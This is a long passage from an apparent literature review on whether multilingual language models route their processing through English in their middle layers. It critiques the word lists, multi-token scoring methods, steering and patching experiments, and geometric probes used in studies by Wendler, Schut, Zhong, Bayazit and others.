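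A definition can make a grammatical word obvious too. Seminar slides from AAMT (2025), the Asia-Pacific Association for Machine Translation, show a Japanese cloze sentence that describes a first-person pronoun. At layer 27, the lens gives "I" a probability of 0.997 and the Japanese answer, 私, 0.0004. But the model has to name the pronoun here rather than use it in a sentence. Any word that fills a cloze definition acts something like a noun, so adding pronouns or prepositions to the list this way would not show how the model handles them in ordinary text.

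### What is known about the released words

Wendler and colleagues describe their list as "mostly nouns" but publish no further breakdown by part of speech, frequency or concreteness. Their paper mentions eight words from the data: virtue, seat, snow, mountain, flower, ball, rock and photograph. All but "virtue" are everyday words for things one can see or touch. These examples may not be typical, since people tend to pick clear ones for a paper.

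The part of speech is uncertain for some entries. The English word "photograph" can be a noun or a verb, but its French version, "photographier", is a verb. The single-token rule gives only indirect evidence about word frequency. Each word's written form must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but a character can be common for reasons other than its use as a word.

The list is public in wendlerc's data set, so these properties are easy to measure. One would look up the English words in a frequency list and a set of concreteness ratings, then fill in the blank in each cloze sentence and tag the word's part of speech in context, because many short English words can be more than one.

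Dumas and colleagues deliberately chose concrete words, taking their concepts from the 200 "picturable" words of Basic English, a simplified vocabulary from 1930. They acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. The 200 prompt pairs in their first patching experiment contain only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. The Llama-2 study also repeats concepts. Its 353 prompts for translation into Chinese combine 120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian, with largely the same concepts in each group.

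Both papers calculate confidence intervals over prompts. If three prompts about "snow" give similar results, they add less information than prompts about three different concepts would. The intervals may then be too narrow, even if the results are applied only to simple nouns.

### One-character words such as 德 and 座

Some of the Chinese words have several meanings or usually appear in longer words. 雪 ("snow") and 山 ("mountain") are ordinary words by themselves, but 德 ("virtue") usually appears in words such as 道德 ("morality") and 美德 (the more usual word for "virtue"). 德 is also short for Germany and represents sounds in foreign names. 座 can mean "seat", though people normally say 座位. It is also the measure word for mountains and buildings, so "a mountain" is 一座山.

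The single-token constraint affects scores unevenly. A model that would normally answer 座位 still gets credit because the word begins with the expected 座, while one that would answer 美德 gets none because the word begins with 美 instead of 德. The solved examples help, because their four one-character answers suggest that the fifth should also have one character. Even so, the model may treat 德 as an unusual answer and give it less probability than it would give 雪.

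The several senses of 德 could also delay its appearance in the middle layers. Its single unembedding row covers virtue, Germany and foreign names, while the row for "virtue" is much more specific. A hidden state that represents the idea of virtue might therefore lie closer to the English row, even if the model has no general bias toward English. If this happens often, ambiguous characters make the English phase look stronger than it is.

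English words have several senses too, so the effect could go the other way for some pairs. Comparing characters with one main sense, such as 雪, with characters with several, such as 德 and 座, would show whether this ambiguity matters. The English-first pattern also appears in German and French, whose lists have no one-character words, which suggests that the ambiguity of single characters isn't the main cause.

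### English as the reference point

English influences each step of the construction, from the choice of words to the sentences, which GPT-4 wrote in English and DeepL then translated. Chinese speakers would probably have described some objects differently, and some of the translated sentences may keep English phrasing.

The translation task depends on English, even though many of its prompts contain none, because Wendler and colleagues used English as a pivot when they built the data. For example, the French "siège" and the Chinese 座 appear on the same line because both are translations of "seat". "Siège" can also mean a headquarters or a military siege, and 座 can also serve as a measure word, so the English word best describes what the two have in common.

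Dumas and colleagues also begin with English words. They later use BabelNet to add synonyms in each language, which makes the scoring fairer but doesn't add concepts that an English speaker would not have listed.

Choosing "seat" as the reference determines which English word a researcher looks for, but it does not make that word probable at layer 50 or make its probability rise before that of the Chinese word. A model with no tendency towards English could score near zero on every English word in the list, so the choice of English reference words does not by itself explain why the experiment finds English.

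The list of 166 sets of parallel words used by Zhong and colleagues is a useful check because it began with Japanese and Chinese vocabulary and added English afterwards. On the Japanese cloze task, the AAMT slides class Llama-2-13B as English-centric, while Swallow, a version of Llama-2 further trained on Japanese, uses a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp, whose training was balanced between the two languages, uses Japanese throughout. So Llama-2 can still use English on a list that did not start from English, while LLM-jp uses Japanese on the same list. This is fairly convincing evidence that the latent language depends on the model as well as the data set.

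The choice of words can still change the size of the effect. English is most likely to appear when a concept has an exact, common English equivalent, and all of these lists include an English equivalent for every concept. Comparing several models on one list cannot remove that advantage, because it applies to every model.

### A test on ordinary sentences

Schut and colleagues provide the main evidence about what such lists leave out. They let Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B, Aya-23-35B and Mixtral-8x22B write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and examined every word. According to their summary of the training data, Aya covers 23 languages, Llama eight, Mixtral five and Gemma only English.

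The LLM-Insight data set has 72 target words, with ten prompts and ten example sentences per word in each language. GPT-4o wrote the text, and native speakers reviewed and corrected it. A typical prompt is "She took a", which could continue with "bus" but also with "walk". Each model generated 720 sentences from these prompts.

For each word in a generated sentence, Schut and colleagues applied the logit lens and collected the English words that appeared across the layers. They gave GPT-4o the original word, its context and this list, and had it pick the closest English word and grade the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). They counted a word as "routed" through English if the grade was 4 or 5.

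The Dutch "vaas" ("vase") gets a 3 for "vessel", which is too low to count, but "waarop" ("on which") counts with a 4 for "how", as does "bleek" ("turned out") with a 5 for "turned". The grading is flexible because automatic translation packages often gave only one translation per word, and the dictionary WordNet doesn't cover grammatical words. Schut and colleagues checked 100 of the grades by hand.

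In Mandarin, English equivalents appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Averaged over all four languages, the figures were 68% for Mixtral and 55% for Llama, with Gemma highest and Aya lowest. Models with more multilingual training seem to show fewer English equivalents, but this does not explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama in French and German, which both models officially support.

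Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may rely more on English, and they count Mixtral among them. Mixtral is smaller than Llama only by the number of parameters it uses for each token, about 39 billion. It has about 141 billion in total, twice as many as Llama, so size is a doubtful explanation for the difference between the two models.

Homographs, such as "water" in English and Dutch, cannot show whether a model used English. Schut and colleagues keep these cases but shade their share of each bar, so readers can subtract them. This problem does not arise in Mandarin, because Chinese and English words never have the same spelling.

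The German figures may need more care because the word comparison was apparently case-sensitive. The published table of overlaps shows no words shared by English and German, although the German list includes "Bank", "Bus", "Film", "Hand" and "Taxi". If the shading in the main graph used the same comparison, it would miss most German homographs.

### Differences between parts of speech

Nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the middle layers. In Aya and Llama, prepositions, determiners (words such as "the" and "some") and conjunctions rarely did. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" for "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English version of "du" or "le". In a Dutch example, "fruit", the verb "kweken" ("grow") and a pronoun had English equivalents, while "en" ("and") did not. "Growing" appeared several tokens before the model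 wrote "kweken".

The distinction is less sharp in the other two models. Mixtral's overall rate was 63% in French and 71% in German. Nouns and verbs don't normally make up that much of a text, so a fair number of other words must also have had English matches. Schut and colleagues make the claim about grammatical words only for Aya and Llama, which is consistent with this.

Some of the difference may come from the matching procedure. "Du" means "of the" in many contexts, so it has no exact one-word equivalent, while "lac" has an obvious one. Long words may also have more chances to match. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so if the list includes every token of a word, a noun split into three tokens could contribute up to 240 decoded items, compared with 80 for a short preposition.

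There is also no baseline for chance matches. A simple control would be to give GPT-4o a word from one sentence and the decoded list from another, then count how often it still awarded a 4. The rates for nouns and prepositions would each need to be compared with this control separately. Without this control, the ranking of the parts of speech is more believable than the exact percentages.

*Language Defaults Before Content* found substantial probability on English function words in the middle layers when the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, which is a further reason for caution. It interprets the middle layers as defaulting to English and other widely used Latin-script languages. In English-to-Russian prompts, Cyrillic tokens had a probability of only 0.05 to 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

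The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. *Language Defaults Before Content* counts any English function word, whether or not it matches the next output word. Schut and colleagues count only a translation of the word the model wrote. A model could give "the" a high probability in a middle layer and then write a Norwegian noun. In that case, "the" would count in the first study but not in the second. It is probably too strong to say that grammatical words bypass English altogether.

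The measurement also does not fully support the word "routed". The procedure tests only whether an English equivalent appeared in some layer, not whether it appeared before the target-language word or whether later layers used it. Schut and colleagues therefore added an experiment that changes the hidden states.

### The steering experiments

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to change what the model writes:

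$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \gamma v_l, \qquad v_l = h_l(\text{love}) - h_l(\text{hate})$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. In this example, the vector should make the text more about love. In practice, Schut and colleagues calculate the difference between sets of sentences, and compare against a general set when a word such as "thermodynamics" has no natural opposite.

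The researchers added one vector for the topic and another for the output language. To produce a Dutch sentence about animals, they could take the topic vector from sentences in English, Dutch or another language, while the language vector pushed the model towards Dutch. An attempt succeeded if the generated sentence contained the target word and was not stuttering or incoherent. They used five held-out words, with 50 prompts, to choose strengths of 5 for the topic vector and 10 for the language vector.

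Topic vectors from English generally worked best, even when the desired output was in another language. The paper shows success rates only in a bar chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely. Steering worked at 20–40% of the layers on average, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The main results come from the best layers, so they may be somewhat inflated.

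Vectors for the same topic in different languages were similar but not interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from all languages would work equally well. They take the fact that English vectors worked better as evidence that the models choose topic words in English.

Another possible explanation is that English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a shared concept because these models have seen far more English. Vectors from Dutch sentences would then be noisier, even if the concept itself were not tied to any language. The steering results show that directions from English text influence non-English output, which the logit lens alone cannot establish, but they do not show that the model forms an English word first.

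In another test, Schut and colleagues mixed a model's hidden states for the same fact about a capital city in two languages and let the model answer. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. This again suggests that factual content is shared across languages but biased towards English, much like the concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed.

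### Do noun-heavy lists overstate the English phase?

As a description of ordinary text, they probably do. In Aya and Llama, nouns have English equivalents much more often than prepositions and determiners, and the word lists consist mainly of nouns. If half the words in a text are of the kind that often has an English match, the average for the whole text is

$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.55$$

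The 80% and 30% are invented, but they average to the 55% that Schut and colleagues measured for Llama. A researcher who tested only the first kind of word would report 80%, which could be accurate for those words but a poor estimate for a newspaper article.

Predictable answers may add to this. In open-ended writing, several continuations are often plausible, and the lens may divide its probability among their English versions. A cloze prompt concentrates the probability on one answer. Schut and colleagues give this difference as a possible reason why their conclusions differ from those of Wendler and colleagues.

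Other features of the lists could have the opposite effect. If whole-word tokens shorten the English phase, a list of single-token Chinese words understates that phase for words that span several tokens. The model may also have learned "snow" so well in every language that it relies on English less than it would for a rare or technical word. Schut and colleagues give no rates by frequency or token count, so it is unclear whether simple nouns overstate the pattern for nouns in general. The argument that the lists overstate it rests mainly on their mix of parts of speech.

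How much this matters depends on the question. Someone worried that English associations affect what a model writes about family or money will care mostly about nouns, verbs and adjectives, which carry most of the meaning. The finding that "du" has no English stage offers them little reassurance. But grammatical words count as much as any others when the question is how much of a model's processing of French goes through English.

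Wendler and colleagues can reasonably reply that they never tried to estimate how common the effect is. They call their tasks "toy-like" and present them as a first step to "illustrate existence". Showing that Llama-2 can assign high probability to "flower" before 花 requires clear cases but not a representative list, and a random sample of French text would have made the result much harder to interpret.

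The reply does not cover later uses of the same list to rank models or languages by how much English they use. Such rankings apply only to simple nouns until someone shows they also hold for other words. Schut and colleagues studied different models with a different measure, so their percentages cannot be used to correct the Llama-2 curves. A better comparison would draw words at random from ordinary text within each part of speech, score them the same way, and weight the results by how often each part of speech occurs. Most of those words would have more than one token in most languages, so the comparison would need a method for scoring multi-token answers.

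## Scoring answers that take more than one token

Zhong and colleagues score every token of an answer instead of only the first. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that they chose two-character words because the meaning of a single Chinese or Japanese character is often unclear. The first token is often not enough to identify a two-character word.

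### Multiplying the token probabilities

Suppose a tokenizer splits the word $w$ into the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The researcher reads the probability of $x_1$ at layer $j$, appends $x_1$ to the prompt whether or not the model would have chosen it, reads $x_2$ at the same layer, and so on. The score is the product:

$$P_j(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_j(x_k \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

Feeding the model the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing. One run per candidate answer is enough, because later tokens don't change the hidden states at earlier positions.

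The product $P_j(w)$ is the probability that the model would produce $w$ with exactly these tokens if one removed all layers after $j$ and attached the unembedding there. Unlike the sum over Start(w), it excludes any other way of splitting the word into tokens.

In one example, Zhong and colleagues ask for the Chinese translation of the French "préparation", which is 准备. Llama-2 spells the first character as the bytes E5, 87 and 86. If 备 has its own token, the score is

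$$P_j(\text{准备}) = P_j(\text{E5}) \cdot P_j(87 \mid \text{E5}) \cdot P_j(86 \mid \text{E5 87}) \cdot P_j(\text{备} \mid \text{准})$$

If 备 also needs three byte tokens, the product has six factors. First-token scoring would stop at E5, which begins the encodings of 4,096 code points. Adding 87 narrows these to 64, and adding 86 leaves only 准. Scoring with the product therefore removes the false matches that make byte tokens hard to interpret.

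Scoring more than one token also helps with English. The top token in Llama-2's middle layers for this prompt is "prepar" with a leading space, which could begin either the English "preparation" or the Spanish "preparar". Scoring the rest of "preparation" would distinguish them.

### Three groups of models

Zhong and colleagues applied the method to their 166 sets of parallel words. They compared Llama-2 with models that other developers had adapted to a second language through continued training, and with models trained from scratch on a more balanced mix:

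| Group | Model | English text | Specialised language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred | Llama-2 (7B and 13B) | 89.7% | none |
| Continued training | Swallow (13B) | 10% | Japanese, 90% |
| Continued training | Chinese-LLaMA-2 (13B) | 0% | Chinese, 100% |
| Continued training | Claire-Mistral (7B) | 0% | French, 100% |
| Continued training | SambaLingo-Arabic (7B) | 25% | Arabic, 75% |
| Balanced | LLM-jp-3 (13B) | 45.8% | Japanese, 48.6% |
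| Balanced | Baichuan2 (13B) | undisclosed | Chinese, undisclosed |
| Balanced | Lucie (7B) | 33.3% | French, 32.1% |
| Balanced | Jais (6.7B) | 59.0% | Arabic, 29.4% |

For the continued-training models, the percentages cover only the additional training, so they exclude all the English that Llama-2 was trained on before it was adapted into Chinese-LLaMA-2. Jais is only loosely "balanced", since it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic.

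In the cloze task, Llama-2 used English as its latent language throughout, while the balanced models other than Lucie-7B relied mainly on their specialised language from the early layers onwards. The continued-training models showed their specialised language in early layers, but most still relied mainly on English. Zhong and colleagues plot the probabilities without listing values, so the size of these differences is hard to state precisely. They put the English peak in Swallow's translation runs at around layer 25 of 40.

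The translation task used English, French, Chinese and Japanese. Swallow showed both English and Japanese in its middle layers for every language pair, while LLM-jp tended to show one of them. In the 2024 experiments, LLM-jp gave Japanese a much higher probability than English when the output was Chinese, and the reverse when the output was French. Both Japanese models therefore seem to give more probability to whichever of their main languages is closer to the target.

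The source language also had an effect. In the balanced models, the probability of a latent language similar to the source rose first, then that of one similar to the target, and finally that of the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade". For French to Chinese in LLM-jp, this would mean English, then Japanese, then Chinese. Swallow didn't fit this pattern between French and Chinese, where its Japanese probability was higher when the target was French. The researchers suspect its training text contained French–Chinese word pairs but could not check.

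They also asked 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, replacing its name with "our country". When they asked in Japanese for the country's official language, Llama-2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp answered "Japanese". To score the middle layers, they used each model's own answers to versions of the questions that named the country. These answers can have any number of tokens, so the test would be difficult without a multi-token score.

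### Longer words start at a disadvantage

Suppose a word's score is the product of its token probabilities, and every token has a probability of 0.3 in some middle layer. A one-token word then scores 0.3, and a three-token word scores $0.3^3 = 0.027$. A four-token word, as 准备 may be in Llama-2, scores about 0.008. An English word could therefore score ten or more times higher just because it is a single token.

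This is less of a problem in the final layer. A model that is about to write 准备 should give the second and third bytes a probability close to one after reading the first, so the extra factors barely lower the product. But in the middle layers, the later bytes may not be readable yet. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so if byte 86 becomes readable only at layer 35, 准备 can't score well before then, even if the model represented the concept at layer 25. This delay would look like an English-first pattern.

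Scoring a word by the product of its token probabilities complicates comparisons between models. Zhong and colleagues report vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama-2, 43,176 for Swallow and 96,867 for the version of LLM-jp they tested in 2024. The Japanese word for "preparation", 準備, appears as a single token in the readings from Swallow and LLM-jp, but Llama-2 almost certainly splits it. The word's score then has one factor in the two Japanese models and several in Llama-2, which favours the study's finding that the models trained on Japanese show more Japanese.

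I doubt that the tokenizers explain all of it. In LLM-jp, the order of English and Japanese reverses when the target language changes, even though the tokenizer and word list stay the same. A fixed length penalty can't produce that reversal. The finding that the target language influences the latent language is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much more Japanese LLM-jp uses than Llama-2.

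A partial check should be easy, because Zhong and colleagues have already found 30 English–Japanese pairs in which both words are single tokens in Swallow. Redrawing Swallow's curves for these pairs alone would show how much the length penalty affects the full list. They used the pairs in a different experiment, which measured the average change in the hidden state between layers 26 and 40. When they added this change to a layer-26 state, the top tokens changed from English to Japanese. They used Swallow because Llama-2 splits many Japanese characters into bytes.

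### What teacher forcing gives away

To score "preparation" in the French-to-Chinese prompt, a researcher has to append "prepar" and read the hidden state at that token. In an ordinary run, the model writes Chinese, so "prepar" does not appear in that position. The first factors of the English and Chinese scores come from the same hidden state, but the later factors come from hidden states computed on different texts.

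The supplied token also reveals much of the answer. After "prepar", the language is probably English and only a few endings are likely. After 准, the answer is very likely Chinese, and the next token is likely to be 备 or one of a few alternatives, such as 确 (准确 means "accurate"). A high probability for the second token therefore shows that the layer can help finish a word, but it is weak evidence of whether the model was using that language before it received the first token.

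*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a related training problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified in 2024. When a model always receives the correct beginning of an answer, it can learn to predict the easy later tokens without learning to make the difficult first choice. They call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. A logit-lens experiment doesn't train the model, so the parallel is loose, but in both cases easy later tokens can hide a poor first choice.

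Teacher forcing is less of a problem when two answers share their beginning, as 音楽 and 音乐 ("music") do. If the tokenizer splits both words after 音, the reading for the second token uses the same hidden state for both.

For other pairs, one could measure how likely "ation" is after "prepar" in an unrelated prompt and subtract this baseline on a log scale. The difference would show how much the prompt contributed. Publishing the first factor separately would be even simpler and would show readers whether a word's score depends mainly on its beginning.

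### The same numbers under three scores

An obvious remedy for the length penalty is to average over the tokens. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data, uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, again with teacher forcing:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(w) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) adapts Zhong and colleagues' product to whole answers in multiple-choice questions and adjusts for length.

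The following invented readings from one middle layer show how the scores differ:

| Word | Token probabilities | First token | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Three uncertain tokens | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.30 |
| Likely start, easy ending | 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.243 | 0.62 |
| Unlikely start, easy ending | 0.03, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.29 |

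The first-token score measures the probability that the layer gives to a word's first token. It ignores later tokens, so it treats the top three words as equal. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) shows that sampling whole words to estimate a model's uncertainty often gives different results from using the first token alone, and that in many cases these results match human behaviour better. The paper suggests that larger vocabularies may reduce the distortion because they contain more words as single tokens.

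The product measures how likely the layer is to produce the whole word. It gives almost the same score to the word with three uncertain tokens and the one with an unlikely first token.

The geometric mean measures how predictable a word's tokens are on average, given the tokens before them. It removes the penalty from the word with three uncertain tokens, but it also gives 0.29 to a word whose first token has a probability of only 3% at that layer, because the later tokens are likely. The geometric mean is not a probability, since its values for different words can add up to more than 1. If three different words each had token probabilities of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90, their geometric means would total 1.87.

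Using the mean log-probability per token can reverse the bias against longer answers instead of removing it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested whether models prefer the correct verb form and found that, after the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher mean log-probability than their one-token plurals. In a latent-language experiment, the same effect would favour languages whose words the tokenizer splits into a few predictable pieces.

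Dividing by bytes instead of tokens can give equally probable translations different scores. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that a per-token average depends on the tokenizer, so two models that give a text the same probability can receive different scores. A per-byte average avoids this when the text is the same, but translations differ in length. "Preparation" has 11 bytes and 准备 has six. If both words had a probability of 0.09, the per-byte averages would be 0.80 for English and 0.67 for Chinese.

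Some evidence suggests that the choice of adjustment changes comparisons between languages. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested an English-only and a Spanish-only model on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The English model led by 5.3 percentage points with the unadjusted score, by 5.9 after adjusting for characters and by 8.0 after adjusting for tokens. When the models had to write their answers, they scored almost the same, at 33.1% and 33.2%. These scores come from final outputs, and writing an answer is a harder task, so the result does not carry over directly to middle layers. But it is a good reason to distrust a language gap that appears under only one kind of adjustment.

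For latent-language experiments, I think it is best to report the product of the token probabilities alongside the first token's probability, and to check the result on answer pairs that have the same number of tokens in both languages. The geometric mean seems the least suitable, because it depends heavily on tokens that teacher forcing makes easy to predict. Bayazit and colleagues avoid fixed answers in some of their tests by generating short continuations from the middle layers.

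### When translations differ in word order

Word order in phrases can differ between languages, and none of these scores can correct for that. English has "the heavy bag" and French has "le sac lourd", literally "the bag heavy". After the article, the next word is "heavy" in English and "sac" in French, so a reading at that position compares two concepts as well as two languages. If "sac" scores higher, the layer may favour French or just the noun.

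Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in each phrase ensures that the two answers being compared have the same meaning, but it can miss an English stage. For example, a middle layer may favour "bag" at the position where French needs "sac". Because this is an English word in French order, it contributes to neither "heavy bag" nor "sac lourd". Schut and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for an English equivalent of each word after the model has written it.

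*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses phrases that differ in this way to study word order itself. It has three sets of examples:

- **Noun phrases:** 197 examples in eight languages, some of which put the adjective first and some the noun.
- **Verbs and objects:** 154 sentences in five languages. "The woman closes the window" becomes "kadın pencereyi kapatır" in Turkish, with the window before the verb.
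- **Modal verbs:** 31 sentences in four languages, such as "the teacher has to sleep".

Each prompt contains one solved translation, then a new source sentence and the beginning of its translation. For example, when the model translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, it receives "J'ai vu la" and has to continue with "pomme rouge". The experiment tracks the noun and the adjective separately in the source language, the target language and English, so it can detect an English word in French order.

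In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the lens gave "apple" a higher probability than "red" before the French words became probable. In translation from French to German, which puts the adjective first, it gave "red" the higher probability. The third model, mGPT, was trained on a balanced mix of languages and showed no English in its middle layers.

This is evidence against the idea that Llama 3 composes an English phrase and then translates it word by word, since "red" would then come first in both directions. It fits the concept-space account of Wendler and colleagues better, if the model has already selected the concept needed at the next position.

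The prompt reveals the output language with "J'ai vu la" and the French word order with the solved example. This should make French words more likely, which makes the appearance of "apple" more convincing. It also means that the experiment can't show how a model would choose the word order without these cues. The study doesn't explain how it scores words with several tokens. It refers to next-token probabilities, so it presumably scores a split word by its first token, which can produce false matches.

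### Word order, language and concept

*Separating Syntax from Language* also uses activation patching to test whether word order affects the output separately from language. In one case, Llama 3 receives a prompt for translating "green car" into French, and the experiment replaces its hidden state at one layer with that from a prompt for translating "red chair" into Dutch. The next word changes with the layer:

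- **Early layers:** "voiture", the French noun for "car".
- **From layer 14:** "verte", French for "green". The model now puts the adjective first, as Dutch does.
- **From layer 17:** "groene", Dutch for "green".
- **From layer 19:** "rode", Dutch for "red".

In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and data set, the word order changed first, then the language, then the concept. The exception was Llama 3 on the verb-and-object sentences, where order and language changed at the same layer. This sequence adds a stage to the earlier finding by Dumas and colleagues that a model determines the output language before the concept.

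The evidence for a separate word-order stage is weaker than the count suggests. For noun phrases, these were the largest average increases in probability after patching, with the layer where each occurred:

| Model | New order only | New order and language | New order, language and concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
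| Llama 3 | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

Changing the order alone never raised the average by more than 0.10. In mGPT, the effect rounded to 0.00 on the other two data sets, so the layer where it peaked means very little there. Without mGPT, the sequence holds in five of six cases, which is still decent support.

Some of the effect in the two larger models comes from a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions. Replacing the head's activity with its average from a language with a different word order slightly shifted the choice between noun and adjective, without making words of that other language more likely. This suggests that the model can represent word order partly independently of language.

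Patching shows when a hidden state carries enough information to change the output to Dutch, which can be well before the lens shows any Dutch words. *Language Defaults Before Content* used a different model and found that characters exclusive to one of two closely related languages separated only from layer 24 onward, well after English function words began to rise. Its patching results mostly followed the same pattern. A "language" stage may therefore begin with a broad preference and become specific later.

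The phrases in the main experiments are short and artificial. A follow-up with 27 natural sentences gave the same sequence in Aya Expanse and mGPT, but in Llama 3 the order and language changes again peaked at the same layer. The sample is too small to tell whether Llama 3 processes natural text differently.

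## Whether other probes confirm the single-token results

Researchers still find English in the middle layers when they don't use a list of expected answers, either by decoding a few words from a middle layer and identifying their language or by adding up the probability on English function words. However, both methods read hidden states through the unembedding, as the original experiments did. Probes that correct the lens or avoid the vocabulary detect less English. Activation patching gives good evidence that languages share representations of concepts, but not that those representations are English.

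### Letting the middle layers write

Bayazit and colleagues compared up to 12 models, from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, and up to 27 languages, although few of their tests include all the models or all the languages. Besides the translation, repetition and cloze tasks, they used two kinds of ordinary text: sentences from PUD, which has the same content in each of its languages, and questions in ten languages from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge.

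Researchers can't build a Start(w) set for ordinary text because they don't know the next word in advance. Bayazit and colleagues instead go to the midpoint of a prompt, take five consecutive positions, and generate short continuations from a middle layer. One version always picks the most probable token. The other samples five continuations from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. GlotLID, a language-identification program, then labels the language of each continuation. For example, a Turkish question might produce a few English words at layer 20 and Turkish ones at layer 30.

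The raw logit lens assigned substantially more probability to English on the INCLUDE questions than in the controlled translation task, though none of the questions was in English. So a researcher putting an English word on the list is not the only reason English appears. The word tasks may understate how often the lens returns English, since they count only one English answer.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the text, the position in the prompt and the scoring all changed at once. Bayazit and colleagues also reduce GlotLID's labels to the candidate languages and normalise them, so even a string of meaningless fragments counts towards some language. They acknowledge that the raw output is difficult to interpret for some models. Rebuilding whole words before classifying them, as *LinguaMap* does, should reduce this problem. A cleaner test would also generate continuations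 from the translation prompts and compare them with the Start(w) scores for the same hidden states.

### Less English with the tuned lens

The tuned lens moved probability towards the task's language and left little for the others. Bayazit and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens may partly replace evidence from the middle layers with the final output language. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason.

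That explanation is more plausible here than for the original tuned lens because of the training text. Bayazit and colleagues trained their lens on web text divided equally among 27 languages, so about 96% of the examples were not in English, and the lens could learn to make this replacement from them.

Still, the raw lens has known biases that a good correction should remove. If the raw lens gave English tokens too much probability in some layers, a shift away from English would be an improvement. The results fit both explanations. Fitting one lens on English text and another on Turkish text, then applying both to the same prompts, would at least show how much the fitting text matters.

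### A probe that ignores the vocabulary

The third method never converts a hidden state into words. Bayazit and colleagues ran up to 100 prompts per language through a model and collected the hidden states at each layer. They then described each language's states as a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a certain spread in each direction. Together, these clouds form a Gaussian mixture model. For a new hidden state $h$, the probability of language $\ell$ is

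$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of the cloud for that language, $\Sigma_\ell$ describes its spread, and $\mathcal{N}$ gives the density of the cloud at $h$. The formula assumes that all languages are equally likely beforehand.

Suppose hidden states vary along one dimension, with English centred at 0, Turkish at 4, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A hidden state at 3 gets a 98% probability of being Turkish. If the Turkish centre moves to 1, the two distributions overlap much more, and a state at 0.75 gets only 56%. Bayazit and colleagues describe this kind of low confidence as mixing between languages.

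On the INCLUDE questions, this geometric probe gave more probability to the question's language, and less to English, than the raw lens did. The difference was clearest between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. The probe also detected mixing earlier than the decoding methods detected any change.

The three models from the controlled word tasks behaved quite differently. As before, dominance is the highest share any language receives, and a pivot is a case where a language other than the prompt's has the highest share.

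| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | English in controlled translation | Geometric probe on INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | often stays fairly probable | dominance drops early, then recovers; pivots to English and other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | weaker | same drop and recovery; a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | weaker still | dominance stays low until the late layers; pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

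For Apertus, the raw lens and the geometric probe both assign English little probability in the late layers, but the geometric probe sometimes assigns more to an unrelated language than to the language of the question. Better multilingual ability doesn't fully predict the pattern. OLMo-2, which is only slightly more accurate than Llama-2 on INCLUDE, had high dominance in nearly every layer, as though its languages stayed separate throughout.

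### Why the geometric probe cannot rule out English

A low English score from the geometric probe doesn't show that there was no English stage, because the probe learns its labels from the language of the input. Suppose a model converted every Turkish sentence into an English-like representation at layer 20. The Turkish cloud for that layer would then consist of those English-like states. The probe could still classify a new one as Turkish if anything distinguished it from a state produced by English text, such as a record that the output must be in Turkish. Bayazit and colleagues similarly note that a hidden state can lie near one language's cluster and decode into another language.

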